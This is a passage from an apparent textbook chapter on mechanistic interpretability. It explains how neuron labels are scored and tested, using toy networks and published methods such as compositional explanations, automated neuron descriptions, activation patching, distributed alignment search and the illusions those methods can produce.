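The label looks perfect to anyone who checks only inputs with activations above 0.6, but these make up just 16% of the inputs that produce the pattern. Sampling every band reveals the problem. Drawing the same number of inputs from each band is sensible, since a random sample would contain few strong ones, but the average must then weight each band by how common it is. A simple average of the last column gives 75% as the share of inputs the label fits, while the correct figure is 58%.

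If the later layers respond mainly to high activations, an interpreter might ignore the weak bands. The interpreter is then labeling a different hidden pattern, such as "v₂₁ above 0.6", and the label should apply only to that pattern.

Near misses are just as useful, because they show where the pattern stops. Borowski and colleagues found that people predicted better when they also saw weakly activating images. Those images came from the opposite extreme, and inputs that almost produce the pattern are more informative. Such inputs are hard to find after a ReLU, because every input that leaves the neuron off has an activation of zero, but the total before the ReLU still distinguishes them. For example, the total of v₂₁ is 0.03 for (0.8, 0.3), which turns the neuron on, and −0.04 for (0.8, 0.4), which leaves it off. This pair shows that x₂ can be positive, but only up to a limit, which neither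 "x₂ is negative" nor "x₁ is greater than x₂" captures.

With photographs or text, we can make near misses by changing one thing at a time. For example, to decide between "cats or cars" and "V-shaped contours", we could try V-shaped contours without a cat or a car, and cats photographed from angles that hide those contours. For neuron 221, we could ask about the meaning of a book instead of a song, or turn the question into a statement.

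Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on more than one dataset. Each dataset needs its own list of strongest inputs. When the researchers compared the ten highest activations from one dataset with the ten highest from another, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, a combined list of ten would have left out one dataset entirely. A label that holds in only one dataset can still be useful if the network will only receive that kind of input, but the interpretation should then name that input domain.

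In some of their measurements, Bolukbasi and colleagues used several datasets and the whole range of activations. They sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, although chance would have produced almost none. BERT seems to have some directions whose meaning carries over from one kind of text to another, but most of the patterns found in one dataset did not hold in all four.

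## Stating what the generating inputs have in common

After gathering inputs from every level of activation, an interpreter has to summarize them in a one-sentence description. Many descriptions fit any short list of inputs, so the result depends on the available vocabulary and on how the interpreter scores the candidate descriptions.

Most scores are based on a label's *precision* and *recall*. Precision is the fraction of inputs fitting the label that also produce the pattern, and recall is the fraction of inputs producing the pattern that also fit the label. The neuron v₂₁ in the two-layer ReLU network is a good test case because we know its preimage exactly. It is on when x₁ > x₂ and 3x₁ > 7x₂, a region with area 12/7 in a square of area 4.

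The label that the strongest input suggested, "x₁ is positive and x₂ is negative", describes a quarter of the square, with area 1, and every input in it switches the neuron on. The precision is therefore 1, but the recall is only 1 ÷ (12/7) = 7/12. To combine precision and recall into a single number, researchers often divide the share of inputs that both fit the label and produce the pattern by the share that do at least one. This ratio is called *intersection over union*, and we can call it the overlap.

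| Label | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ is positive and x₂ is negative | 1 | 7/12 | 0.58 |
| x₂ is negative | 3/4 | 7/8 | 0.68 |
| x₁ is greater than x₂ | 6/7 | 1 | 0.86 |
| x₁ is greater than x₂, and 3x₁ is greater than 7x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"x₂ is negative" has a higher overlap than the label from the strongest input, but it makes a worse premise. "x₁ is positive and x₂ is negative, so v₂₁ is on, so the answer is class 1" is a valid argument, although it doesn't cover every input that leads to class 1. "x₂ is negative, so v₂₁ is on" is false for (−0.9, −0.5). Overlap doesn't distinguish between precision and recall, but an argument that starts from the label needs high precision, while one that infers the label from the pattern needs high recall.

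### Combining known concepts

If somebody has already marked which inputs show water, a bed or the colour blue, a program can search for the combination of these concepts that best matches a neuron. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended an earlier method, NetDissect, which gives each neuron a single concept. Their search works as follows:

1. Score every concept by its overlap with the neuron's active inputs and keep the ten best.
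2. Extend each of these with every other concept, using "and", "or" and "not".
3. Keep the ten best new formulas, and repeat until the formulas reach a chosen length.

If the only concepts for v₂₁ are "x₁ is positive" and "x₂ is negative", the search returns "x₂ is negative", because no combination of the two has a higher overlap. It can't find "x₁ is greater than x₂", since nobody supplied that concept.

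Mu and Andreas applied the search to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes. Their images had pixel-by-pixel annotations for 1,105 concepts, so each position in an image counted as a separate input. A unit counted as active where its activation was in its top 0.5%. The average overlap was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. NetDissect labelled one unit "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. The ten-concept formula for that unit covered pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, with an overlap of 0.17.

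These numbers look low partly because of the 0.5% cut-off. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, its overlap with such a small pattern can't exceed 0.1, however reliably the unit responds to it. The precision is low because the label doesn't specify strength. Similarly, if we keep only activations of v₂₁ above 0.8, the label "x₁ is positive and x₂ is negative" has a recall of 1 but a precision, and therefore an overlap, of about 0.07.

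The formulas still need interpreting. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. The images for one formula, "cradle or autobus or fire escape", share vertical rails, but the formula makes the unit sound polysemantic because the annotations had no concept for those rails. The search found the right inputs, but a person had to state what they had in common.

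The labels also helped predict mistakes. One unit responded to water that was not blue and contributed to the answer "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas made the water in a picture blue, the answer changed to "grotto". They also studied a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One of its neurons responded to "nobody" in the second sentence. Changing "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" made the network answer "contradiction", although the correct answer was "neither". Such tests show that a label is useful, but changing the input affects many neurons at once.

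A longer formula can raise the overlap without describing the neuron better, so scores are comparable only between formulas of similar length. The overlap also depends on how common the pattern is. If a pattern covers half of all pixels and an unrelated label covers a random half, their overlap is 1/3 by chance.

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and searched for a separate formula for each. In ResNet-18, the average overlap was 0.27 for the lowest range and 0.09 for the highest. But the labels for the lowest range were mostly lists of colours and other common things, such as "black or blue or grey", and untrained networks received similar labels in every range, so the best scores went to the least informative labels. They also judged by hand, which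 they warn is subjective, that about 85% of neurons respond to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found for the highest activations.

The usual search can miss better formulas because it keeps only a few candidates at each step. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) developed a search that always finds the formula with the highest overlap under the usual restrictions. It calculates an upper limit on the overlap each partial formula could reach, and drops the partial formulas that can't beat the best score guaranteed so far. With formulas of up to three concepts and overlapping annotations, the usual search had missed the best formula for 9% of units in ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. The gain in overlap was small, from 0.073 to 0.077 on average for the affected ResNet units.

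Formulas with similar scores can still differ greatly in meaning. For one unit, the usual search returned "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room", while the exact search returned "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit". Both have the same overlap because the dataset contains no ball pit in a dining room. Only the first formula implies that a ball pit in a dining room would leave the unit inactive, and nothing in the data supports this.

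As *CoSy* (2024) points out, the method needs images with annotated regions and mainly suits convolutional neurons.

### Searching a hierarchy of two million classes

A larger vocabulary reduces the risk that the right concept is missing. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) uses a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia. It examines the 64 neurons in a late layer of an image network that distinguishes ten types of scene, including bathrooms, streets and skyscrapers.

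For each neuron, they selected two groups from 1,370 annotated images. Positive examples activated the neuron to at least 80% of its maximum, and negative examples to at most 20%. They matched the objects in each image to classes in the hierarchy by name. A program then searched for a class or combination of classes that fits the positive examples but not the negative ones, a method called *concept induction*. Because the method uses the hierarchy, it can find a class such as "vehicle" even when the annotations list only cars and buses.

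The program ranks labels by *coverage*, the share of examples it sorts correctly:

coverage = (positive examples that fit + negative examples that don't fit) / all examples.

For neuron 1, the best label was "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994. However, a poor label can also have high coverage if positive examples are rare. With 10 positive and 990 negative examples, a label that fits no image would have a coverage of 0.99. Every label in the study had a coverage above 0.96, yet some did not predict activation on new images at all. "Plank and casserole", the label for neuron 58, had a coverage of 0.998, but about 4% of new images found with those words activated the neuron, no higher than the share among other images.

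Dalal and colleagues therefore treated each label as a hypothesis and tested it on images from a Google search for its words. As a test of precision, they confirmed a label if at least 80% of these images activated the neuron, and 20 labels passed. The "crosswalk" neuron was activated by 89% of the images for its own label, compared with 29% of the images found with other labels. On a further set of images, 19 of the 20 neurons had significantly higher activations for their own label. The exception was the "building" neuron, which was activated by 81% of the matching images and 73% of the others.

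These percentages seem to count every image that activated the neuron at all, although the paper says they count only images that reached 80% of its maximum activation. Neuron 1's maximum was 10.90, so the cut-off would be 8.72. If 91% of the crosswalk images in the second test had reached it, their average activation would have been at least 7.9, but the paper gives 4.17. For all 20 neurons, the median activation for other images is zero exactly when the percentage reported for those images is below 50, as it would be if the percentages counted every activation. The confirmed pattern is therefore probably "neuron 1 above zero", even though the label came from much stronger activations.

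Recall may be much lower than precision. Suppose 5% of the images that a network receives show crosswalks. If the neuron is active for 89% of these and 29% of the rest, only about 14% of the images that activate it show a crosswalk. Dalal and colleagues noted that other road elements may also activate neuron 1, and bushes were among the program's next suggestions. Crosswalks might therefore be one of several things that activate the neuron, or one case of a wider condition such as "seen from a road".

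### Letting a language model write the label

A later paper by Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, compared concept induction with two other sources of labels for the same network. CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on both images and text, chose labels from 20,000 common English words. The language model GPT-4 received lists of the objects in the positive and negative images and named what set the positive ones apart. The test confirmed 20 labels from concept induction, 8 from CLIP-Dissect and 27 from GPT-4.

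GPT-4's lead matters less for reading the network as an argument, because many of its confirmed labels were "Kitchen", "Bathroom", "Living Room" or "Street Scene", which nearly repeat the answers the network can give. "Crosswalk", which also passed the test, is a more useful intermediate step towards "street", but the test doesn't score it any higher.

A language model can also write a full sentence and help to score it. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, did this for all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL:

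1. GPT-4 read text excerpts that activated a neuron strongly, with the activation for each token, and wrote a short description.
2. Another run of GPT-4 saw only the description and predicted the activation for each token in other excerpts.
3. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

Over 1,000 neurons received descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but most descriptions scored poorly. A description may score poorly because the neuron has no simple meaning, because the first run failed to find its meaning, or because the second run applied a good description badly.

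Correlation also gives more weight to strong inputs. We can score a label for v₂₁ by predicting the same activation for every input that fits it and zero for every other input. Over the whole square, predictions from the label "x₁ is positive and x₂ is negative" have a correlation of 0.83 with the true activations, while predictions from the exact description of when v₂₁ is on have a correlation of only 0.73. The exact description scores lower because it treats an activation of 0.01 like an activation of 1, whereas the narrower label leaves out mostly weak inputs. Predictions that varied with the inputs could score higher than either. The narrower label's high score is reasonable if the label is meant to describe strong activations, but it can't confirm that the label describes when v₂₁ is above zero.

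Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed scores that require less computation and applied them to the features of sparse autoencoders. In *detection*, a language model reads a description and decides which of several texts activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, the model sees texts with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues also drew examples from different levels of activation and found that descriptions based only on the strongest examples tend to be too narrow to fit the rest.

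If half of the inputs activate v₂₁ and the judge applies each label perfectly, "x₁ is positive and x₂ is negative" gets a detection score of 79%, because it is right for 7/12 of the active inputs and all the inactive ones. "x₁ is greater than x₂" gets 94%, because it is right for all the active inputs and 7/8 of the inactive ones. The exact description gets 100%, so the score puts the labels in a sensible order. But if all the active examples have activations above 0.6, the first label gets 100% too.

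Testing a description on equal numbers of active and inactive texts can hide low precision. If a feature is active for one text in 1,000, a description that fits all of these texts and 5% of the others scores 97.5% in detection, but only 2% of the texts it fits activate the feature. Random inactive texts are usually easy to reject, so using near misses would make the test harder.

Work from 2026, such as *NeuronScope*, gives each cluster of texts that activate a neuron its own description. A good score still isn't evidence of a learned step, because descriptions for an untrained GPT-2 also scored well.

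### Measuring how strongly a neuron supports a proposition

With all these labels, a proposition is either right or wrong for a pattern, and most of the labels require a threshold. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, instead treat a neuron as a reason that can support many propositions to different degrees. They sample a set of inputs and list the neuron's activation for each one, which gives the neuron's *reasons vector*. A proposition is again a set of inputs, here called A.

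To measure the support for A, start with a prior probability for each input. Multiply it by e^r, where r is the neuron's activation for that input, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This raises the probability of inputs with high activations. The strength of support is

½ log(posterior odds of A / prior odds of A),

where the odds of A are its probability divided by the probability of everything outside A. A positive strength supports A and a negative one counts against it. If all inputs start with the same probability, the formula compares two averages:

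½ log(average of e^r inside A / average of e^r outside A).

Suppose there are four equally likely inputs, two of them in A, and a neuron has zero activation outside A. If its activations inside A are 2 and 0, the strength is ½ log((e² + 1)/2) = 0.72. If they are 1 and 1, it is ½ log(e) = 0.50. The average activation is the same in both cases, but one strong response gives a higher strength than two moderate ones. Weak responses still contribute, so the interpreter doesn't need to choose a threshold for a strong response.

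The method also avoids the threshold problem in the clinic's counting network. The neuron g₁ has an activation of 0 for patients with no positive test, 1 for patients with exactly one, and 2 for patients with both. It supports "at least one test is positive" with a strength of 0.73 and "both tests are positive" with a strength of 0.62. With a threshold, we would have to choose one of these labels.

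However, like a nonzero threshold, the strength depends on the neuron's scale, which can change without affecting the network's answers. In the four-input example, doubling the activations raises one strength from 0.72 to 1.66 and the other from 0.50 to 1. As the scale increases further, the result eventually depends almost entirely on the strongest input inside A and the strongest outside it. A neuron can therefore rank highly because its activations are large, even if its outgoing weights are so small that it hardly affects the answer.

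Hornischer and Leitgeb first tested the method on LeNet, a small image network that they trained to over 99% accuracy on handwritten digits. They sampled 1,024 test images and measured how strongly each neuron supported propositions such as "the image shows a 3". One neuron supported that proposition with a strength of 2.36, which multiplies the odds by about 112 and so raises a probability of 10% to about 93%. Neurons in early layers gave little support for or against the propositions, while those in later layers gave more. Each output neuron strongly supported its own digit and counted against the others.

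They then changed activations in a hidden layer near the output. For images of a given digit, they took the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against it and replaced each activation a with m − 3a, where m is the neuron's average. For example, an activation of −1 in a neuron with an average of 0.5 would become 3.5. For every digit except 1, this changed the network's answer every time. To make the network answer with a chosen digit when shown images of other digits, they took the 20 neurons that most strongly supported the chosen digit and used m − 5a. This is harder because only one new answer counts as a success. It worked about 60% of the time for all digits except 3, 4 and 9.

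These results suggest that the strengths identify neurons that matter for the answer. But the main text gives no comparison with 20 random neurons, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from choosing the right neurons and how much from making such large changes. The propositions are also the network's own possible conclusions. The method can score any proposition, but someone has to supply the set of inputs for it. For "has a loop at the bottom", that means labelling images by hand or with another model.

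As a further check, Hornischer and Leitgeb compared 4,096 test images by their activations in the hidden layer. Images of the same digit clustered in that layer but not in the first convolutional layer. This fits the higher strengths near the output, though any accurate classifier has to separate the digits at some layer.

The strengths can also serve as a training goal. Hornischer and Leitgeb trained a second LeNet with a penalty for output neurons that gave weak support to their own digit. Its accuracy stayed above 99%, and producing a chosen digit now worked in 60% to 80% of cases for every digit. The second network was also more accurate on images with small changes designed to mislead it. At one level of distortion it was right 78.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the network without the penalty, and at a higher level the figures were 44.6% and 27.1%.

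Networks that predict whether a person's income is above a threshold were trained with and without a penalty on differences between men and women in how strongly the output supported a positive prediction. With a threshold of $25,000, the penalty reduced this difference without affecting accuracy. With a threshold of $50,000, both networks had a perfect score on this measure, but the one trained with the penalty did better on one of two standard measures of fairness.

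Their last test used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model. They used 1,024 film-review sentences to find the activations that most strongly supported "the sentence is positive" and "the sentence is negative". They then asked the model to classify 500 other sentences. Changing ten activations in the last layer, five that supported the correct answer and five that counted against it, flipped 97.9% of correct "positive" answers and 98.6% of correct "negative" ones.

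These activations come from the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its results. Single coordinates are less natural units there than neurons after a ReLU. The multiplier of a also varied between 3, 5 and 7 across the experiments. Because there are only two possible answers, general damage to the model could cause some of the flips. A comparison with random coordinates would help here too.

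### Describing a pattern by what it causes

A neuron's activations can be misleading about its role. The network's output is g₁ − 2g₂, so raising g₁ always pushes the answer towards "the tests disagree", and g₂ corrects the answer when both tests are positive. Yet g₁ has a strength of −0.22 for the proposition "the tests disagree", which suggests that it counts slightly against disagreement. The strength is negative because g₁ is most active when both tests are positive.

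In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) argue that a description should also cover how a feature affects a language model's output. They estimate this effect in two ways. The first method applies the model's final weights directly to the feature's direction and lists the tokens whose scores rise most. This requires little computation, but it skips every layer in between, so it may be misleading for features far from the output. The second method amplifies the feature while the model processes some texts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. A language model then turns either list into a description.

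The researchers tested each description against the feature's inputs and its outputs. In the input test, a language model wrote texts that fitted the description, and the researchers checked whether these activated the feature. In the output test, they amplified the feature while the model being studied wrote text, and a language model judged whether the text matched the description. Descriptions based on outputs did better on the output test than those based on inputs, and combining the two kinds gave the best results across both tests. Output-based descriptions also helped the researchers find activating inputs for some features that had seemed never to activate.

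An output description alone rarely gives a premise. In the clinic's difference network, h₁ and h₂ both push the answer towards "the tests disagree", as g₁ does in the counting network, so all three would get the same output description. But h₁ is active only when the first test alone is positive, h₂ only when the second alone is, and g₁ when at least one is. Describing these inputs supplies the missing premises. For g₁, the input and output descriptions together give the premise that at least one test is positive, and that this counts towards disagreement.

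## Testing whether later layers use the step as stated

A label can misdescribe the step even if it fits every input used to generate it, because later layers may not use the pattern it describes or may use it in another way.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) includes a tiny network that shows how a pattern can go unused. The network takes a number x, has three hidden neurons with activations (x, 0, x), and outputs 0h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The label "x is positive" fits the pattern "h₁ above 0" perfectly, but h₁ has an outgoing weight of zero, so the network doesn't use this information. The output depends entirely on h₃, which has exactly the same generating inputs as h₁. Studying generating inputs therefore can't distinguish the two neurons.

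Later layers can also use a pattern differently from how its label suggests. In the two-layer ReLU network, v₁₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so the label "x₁ is greater than x₂" is exactly right for the pattern "v₁₁ on". But for the input (1, 0.8), the label is true and the answer is class 2, so a reader who inferred class 1 from the label would be wrong.

### Swapping one hidden value

An *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching, tests a label by combining two runs:

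1. Run the network on a *base* input and a *source* input.
2. Run the base input again, but replace the activations that make up the hidden pattern with their values from the source run. Compute the later layers as usual.
3. Work out what the answer should be if the stated proposition had the truth value it has for the source, with everything else as it is for the base. Compare this with the output.

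Take (1, 1) as the base. Its first layer holds v₁₁ = 0 and v₁₂ = 2, and the answer is class 2. The source (1, −1) has v₁₁ = 2. Copying that value into the base run gives v₂₁ = ReLU(0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 2) = 0.6 and v₂₂ = 0, so the output is (0.6, −0.6) and the answer changes to class 1. The argument predicts this change, because x₁ is greater than x₂ in the source. Other sources give other results for the same base:

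| Source | v₁₁ copied into the base run | v₂₁ | v₂₂ | Answer | Answer predicted from "x₁ is greater than x₂" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | Class 1 | Class 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | Class 1 | Class 1 |
| (1, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | Class 2 | Class 1 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | Class 2 | Class 2 |

The label is true of the first three sources, but only two of them change the answer. The next layer compares v₁₁ with 0.4v₁₂, so the size of v₁₁ matters, not only whether it is on.

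A swapped value always comes from a real input, whereas the changes that Hornischer and Leitgeb made could push a neuron to a value that no input produces. Swapping can still create a combination of values that no input produces. For example, v₁₁ = 2 and v₁₂ = 2 together would require the input (2, 0), which is outside the square. If we draw the base and the source at random from the square, about one pair in 24 leads to such an impossible state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless cases, where the only unusual activations are ones that later layers ignore, from pernicious ones, where the unusual state activates parts of the network that would otherwise be inactive.

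### Comparing a network with an algorithm

An argument usually has several steps, and we want to test them together. *Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a short algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. In the version of Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, the algorithm has named variables, each computed from earlier ones. An *alignment* assigns a group of neurons to each variable, together with a function τ that translates the neurons' activations into the variable's value. The algorithm H is a *constructive abstraction* of the network L if, for every input **x** and every change that sets some neurons I to values i,

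τ(L with I set to i, run on **x**) = H with τ(I set to i), run on τ(**x**).

In other words, we get the same thing whether we change the network and then translate the result, or translate first and then make the matching change in the algorithm.

Trained networks rarely meet this condition exactly, so researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. For the algorithm "class 1 if x₁ is greater than x₂, otherwise not class 1", with its one variable aligned to v₁₁, the IIA over random pairs from the square is 94%. This is high even though the algorithm leaves out the comparison with v₁₂.

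Swaps can also distinguish networks that behave identically. The clinic's counting network outputs g₁ − 2g₂. If we align g₁ with "at least one test is positive" and g₂ with "both are positive", and read a positive output as "the tests disagree", every possible swap gives the answer expected from "at least one and not both". For example, copying g₂ = 1 into the run for a patient with one positive test gives 1 − 2 = −1, so the network no longer reports disagreement.

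The rival algorithm, "only the first is positive, or only the second is", fails on this network. Suppose the base patient has two negative tests, and we swap in the step "only the first is positive" from a source patient. According to the algorithm, the answer should change to "disagree" if the source has only the first test positive, but not if the source has only the second positive. Yet both sources have the same hidden activations, g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 0, so they must have the same effect, whichever neurons or directions we swap. The counting algorithm likewise fails on the difference network, where patients with no positive tests and patients with two have identical activations.

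### Distributed alignment search

If a step lies along a direction across several neurons, swapping single neurons can fail even though the network computes the step. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a layer that has no ReLU. Two inputs are each 0 or 1, and the network's answer is "true" when the output is positive:

H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = H₁ + H₂ − 1.8

The network computes "both inputs are on", and 0.94H₁ + 0.34H₂ equals the first input, x₁, exactly. Swapping the value along that direction from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1), while leaving the perpendicular direction unchanged, gives an output of 0.08, which is true, as it should be if x₁ were on. Copying only H₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is false, so H₁ alone does not stand for "the first input is on".

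*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds such directions automatically:

1. Write down an algorithm, and compute its answer for many swaps.
2. Choose a layer and the number of dimensions k for each variable. Start with some rotation matrix R, a change of axes that preserves lengths and angles.
3. For a base with activations **h**_b and a source with activations **h**_s, compute R**h**_b and R**h**_s. Replace k entries of R**h**_b with the matching entries of R**h**_s, rotate back with R⁻¹, and finish the run.
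4. Adjust R by gradient descent so that the output moves closer to the algorithm's answer. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Measure the IIA with the final R.

Someone still has to choose k. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a version called Boundless DAS, which learns the number of dimensions as well.

In their first experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to compare two pairs of objects. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, as in (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and "false" if only one pair matches, as in (A, B, C, C). The network learned the task perfectly. The natural algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the two results. The table gives the IIA for a network with 16 neurons per layer, where guessing would score about 0.5.

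| Intermediate variables and method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities, DAS | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Both equalities, best groups of whole neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Equality of the left pair only, DAS | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object, DAS | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

In the first layer, the network therefore seems to encode the two equalities in directions that don't correspond to any group of whole neurons. The identity of the first object scores near chance, so the method doesn't succeed with just any algorithm. Geiger and colleagues also looked for the first object's identity within the directions for the left equality and didn't find it (0.51), which suggests that the network represents the relation itself and not merely the objects. These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the same swaps that trained the rotation,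 so they may be a little high.

The same check had a different outcome on BERT. The researchers used a version trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, as when "in a taxi" becomes "in a car". A "not" in both sentences reverses the answer. An algorithm with one variable for "the first word entails the second" and another for "there is a negation" reached an IIA of 1.00 in layer 9. By the usual standard, this would establish "the first word entails the second" as a step. But when the researchers split that variable's directions further, they could treat them as two parts that stored the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The layer apparently holds both words, and later computation works out how they are related. The label was true of the right sentence pairs and passed every swap, but it placed the inference too early, which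 the researchers found only by testing a further hypothesis about what the step contained.

### Directions that pass without carrying the step

DAS optimises the score that later serves as evidence, so it may find a direction that passes the test for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues show how this can happen in the network with activations (x, 0, x), where only h₃ carries x to the output. Suppose the base input is x = 1, with activations (1, 0, 1), and the source input is x = 3, with activations (3, 0, 3). Replacing the base's component along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ with the source's adds 1 to both h₁ and h₂, giving (2, 1, 1). The output is then 2h₂ + h₃ = 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as if the swap had replaced x.

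This works although neither neuron carries the signal and swapping either one alone changes nothing. The neuron h₁ varies with x but has no effect, while h₂ would have an effect but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it *dormant*. The diagonal combines the two neurons, so swapping along it uses the difference in h₁ to push h₂ to a value it never has in normal use.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom met, and Tom handed the ball to" with the name that isn't repeated. Earlier research had found that the model relies on a signal for which of the two names came first, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to the task. They nevertheless used DAS to look for the signal among that MLP's neurons, and also in the residual stream after the layer. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct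 name each swap removed. A figure above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What they swapped | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without the part that the relevant later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part that should make no difference is removed, and swapping the whole layer even improves the model's performance slightly. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. Tests on factual recall produced a similar illusion, in which a swap along one direction in an MLP could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but not once the part that should make no difference was removed. For the same reason, being able to edit a fact in a layer doesn't show that the layer stores it.

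It is not entirely clear that this is an illusion. Makelov and colleagues concede that, under a different choice of axes in their small network, the diagonal becomes the normal carrier of x and two other directions become the unused and dormant pair. An MLP could also contain two real signals that usually cancel out, but they consider this unlikely as a general explanation because they found a working direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argued that one part of a network may write information along a direction that only partly overlaps with what later parts read. A genuine step could then include a component that the later weights ignore, so finding such a component doesn't prove that the step is spurious.

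Sutter and colleagues give an example that this reply doesn't cover. Suppose a language model has one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. In English, the subject's gender doesn't affect the verb. Write the activations along the two directions as (−1, −0.5) for "the man" and (1, −0.5) for "the woman", and let the verb be plural when the second number is positive. Swapping the component along the diagonal from "the woman" into "the man" adds 1 to both numbers, giving (0, 0.5). The verb becomes plural, as though the model had a rule that women take plural verbs. Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. Unlike the dormant neuron, both directions may be in regular use, but for different purposes.

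They produced this effect in the language model Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by an adjustable linear map on two dimensions. They then applied the same method to a more plausible step, "carry the one", in Llama 3.1 8B. Swapping the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Such swaps usually worked with the extra linear map, though they had failed with rotations alone. But deleting the two dimensions only lowered the model's addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, and the same carry signal could also shift the answer by amounts other than 10. The model could evidently carry without these dimensions, although models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

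In a plot of the two dimensions, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output, which was another warning sign. For genuine subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the inputs already lay in the region that produced the correct verb. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under stricter conditions, a pure rotation can find a parasite feature, so limiting the search to rotations lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

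### Several algorithms for one network

A direction might pass every check above and still not settle which argument the network implements. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions and kept them small enough to enumerate the possible explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed exclusive-or, the clinic's task of detecting disagreement. They tested two candidate algorithms, and each reached an IIA of 1 in more than one place in the network. When they started from the network's parts instead of a candidate algorithm, they found many subnetworks that computed exclusive-or perfectly on their own. The neurons in a given subnetwork could be read as logic gates in several consistent ways.

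Neither of the clinic's two networks could have been using the other's algorithm, because each had discarded the information that the other's algorithm needed. A trained network with spare capacity may discard less, in which case more than one algorithm fits.

A phenomenon often has several explanations that need not conflict, such as a detailed one and a simplified one. Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail, so these do conflict. They discuss three responses: accepting any explanation that lets us predict or control the network, adopting stricter criteria, or requiring an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. The first may be enough for someone who only wants to change an answer reliably, but not for someone who wants to know which premises the network used.

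The problem gets worse if we let the alignment be more complicated than a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with arbitrary invertible maps, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, given some further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
- Every input has its own distinct activations in every layer.
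- Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps can match the order of the layers.

Roughly, if the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer after a swap, and produce activations that lead to that answer. The map then performs the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network. This argument doesn't apply to the clinic's counting network, because two kinds of patient have the same activations, which breaks the second assumption. But Sutter and colleagues argue that large language models satisfy that assumption well in practice.

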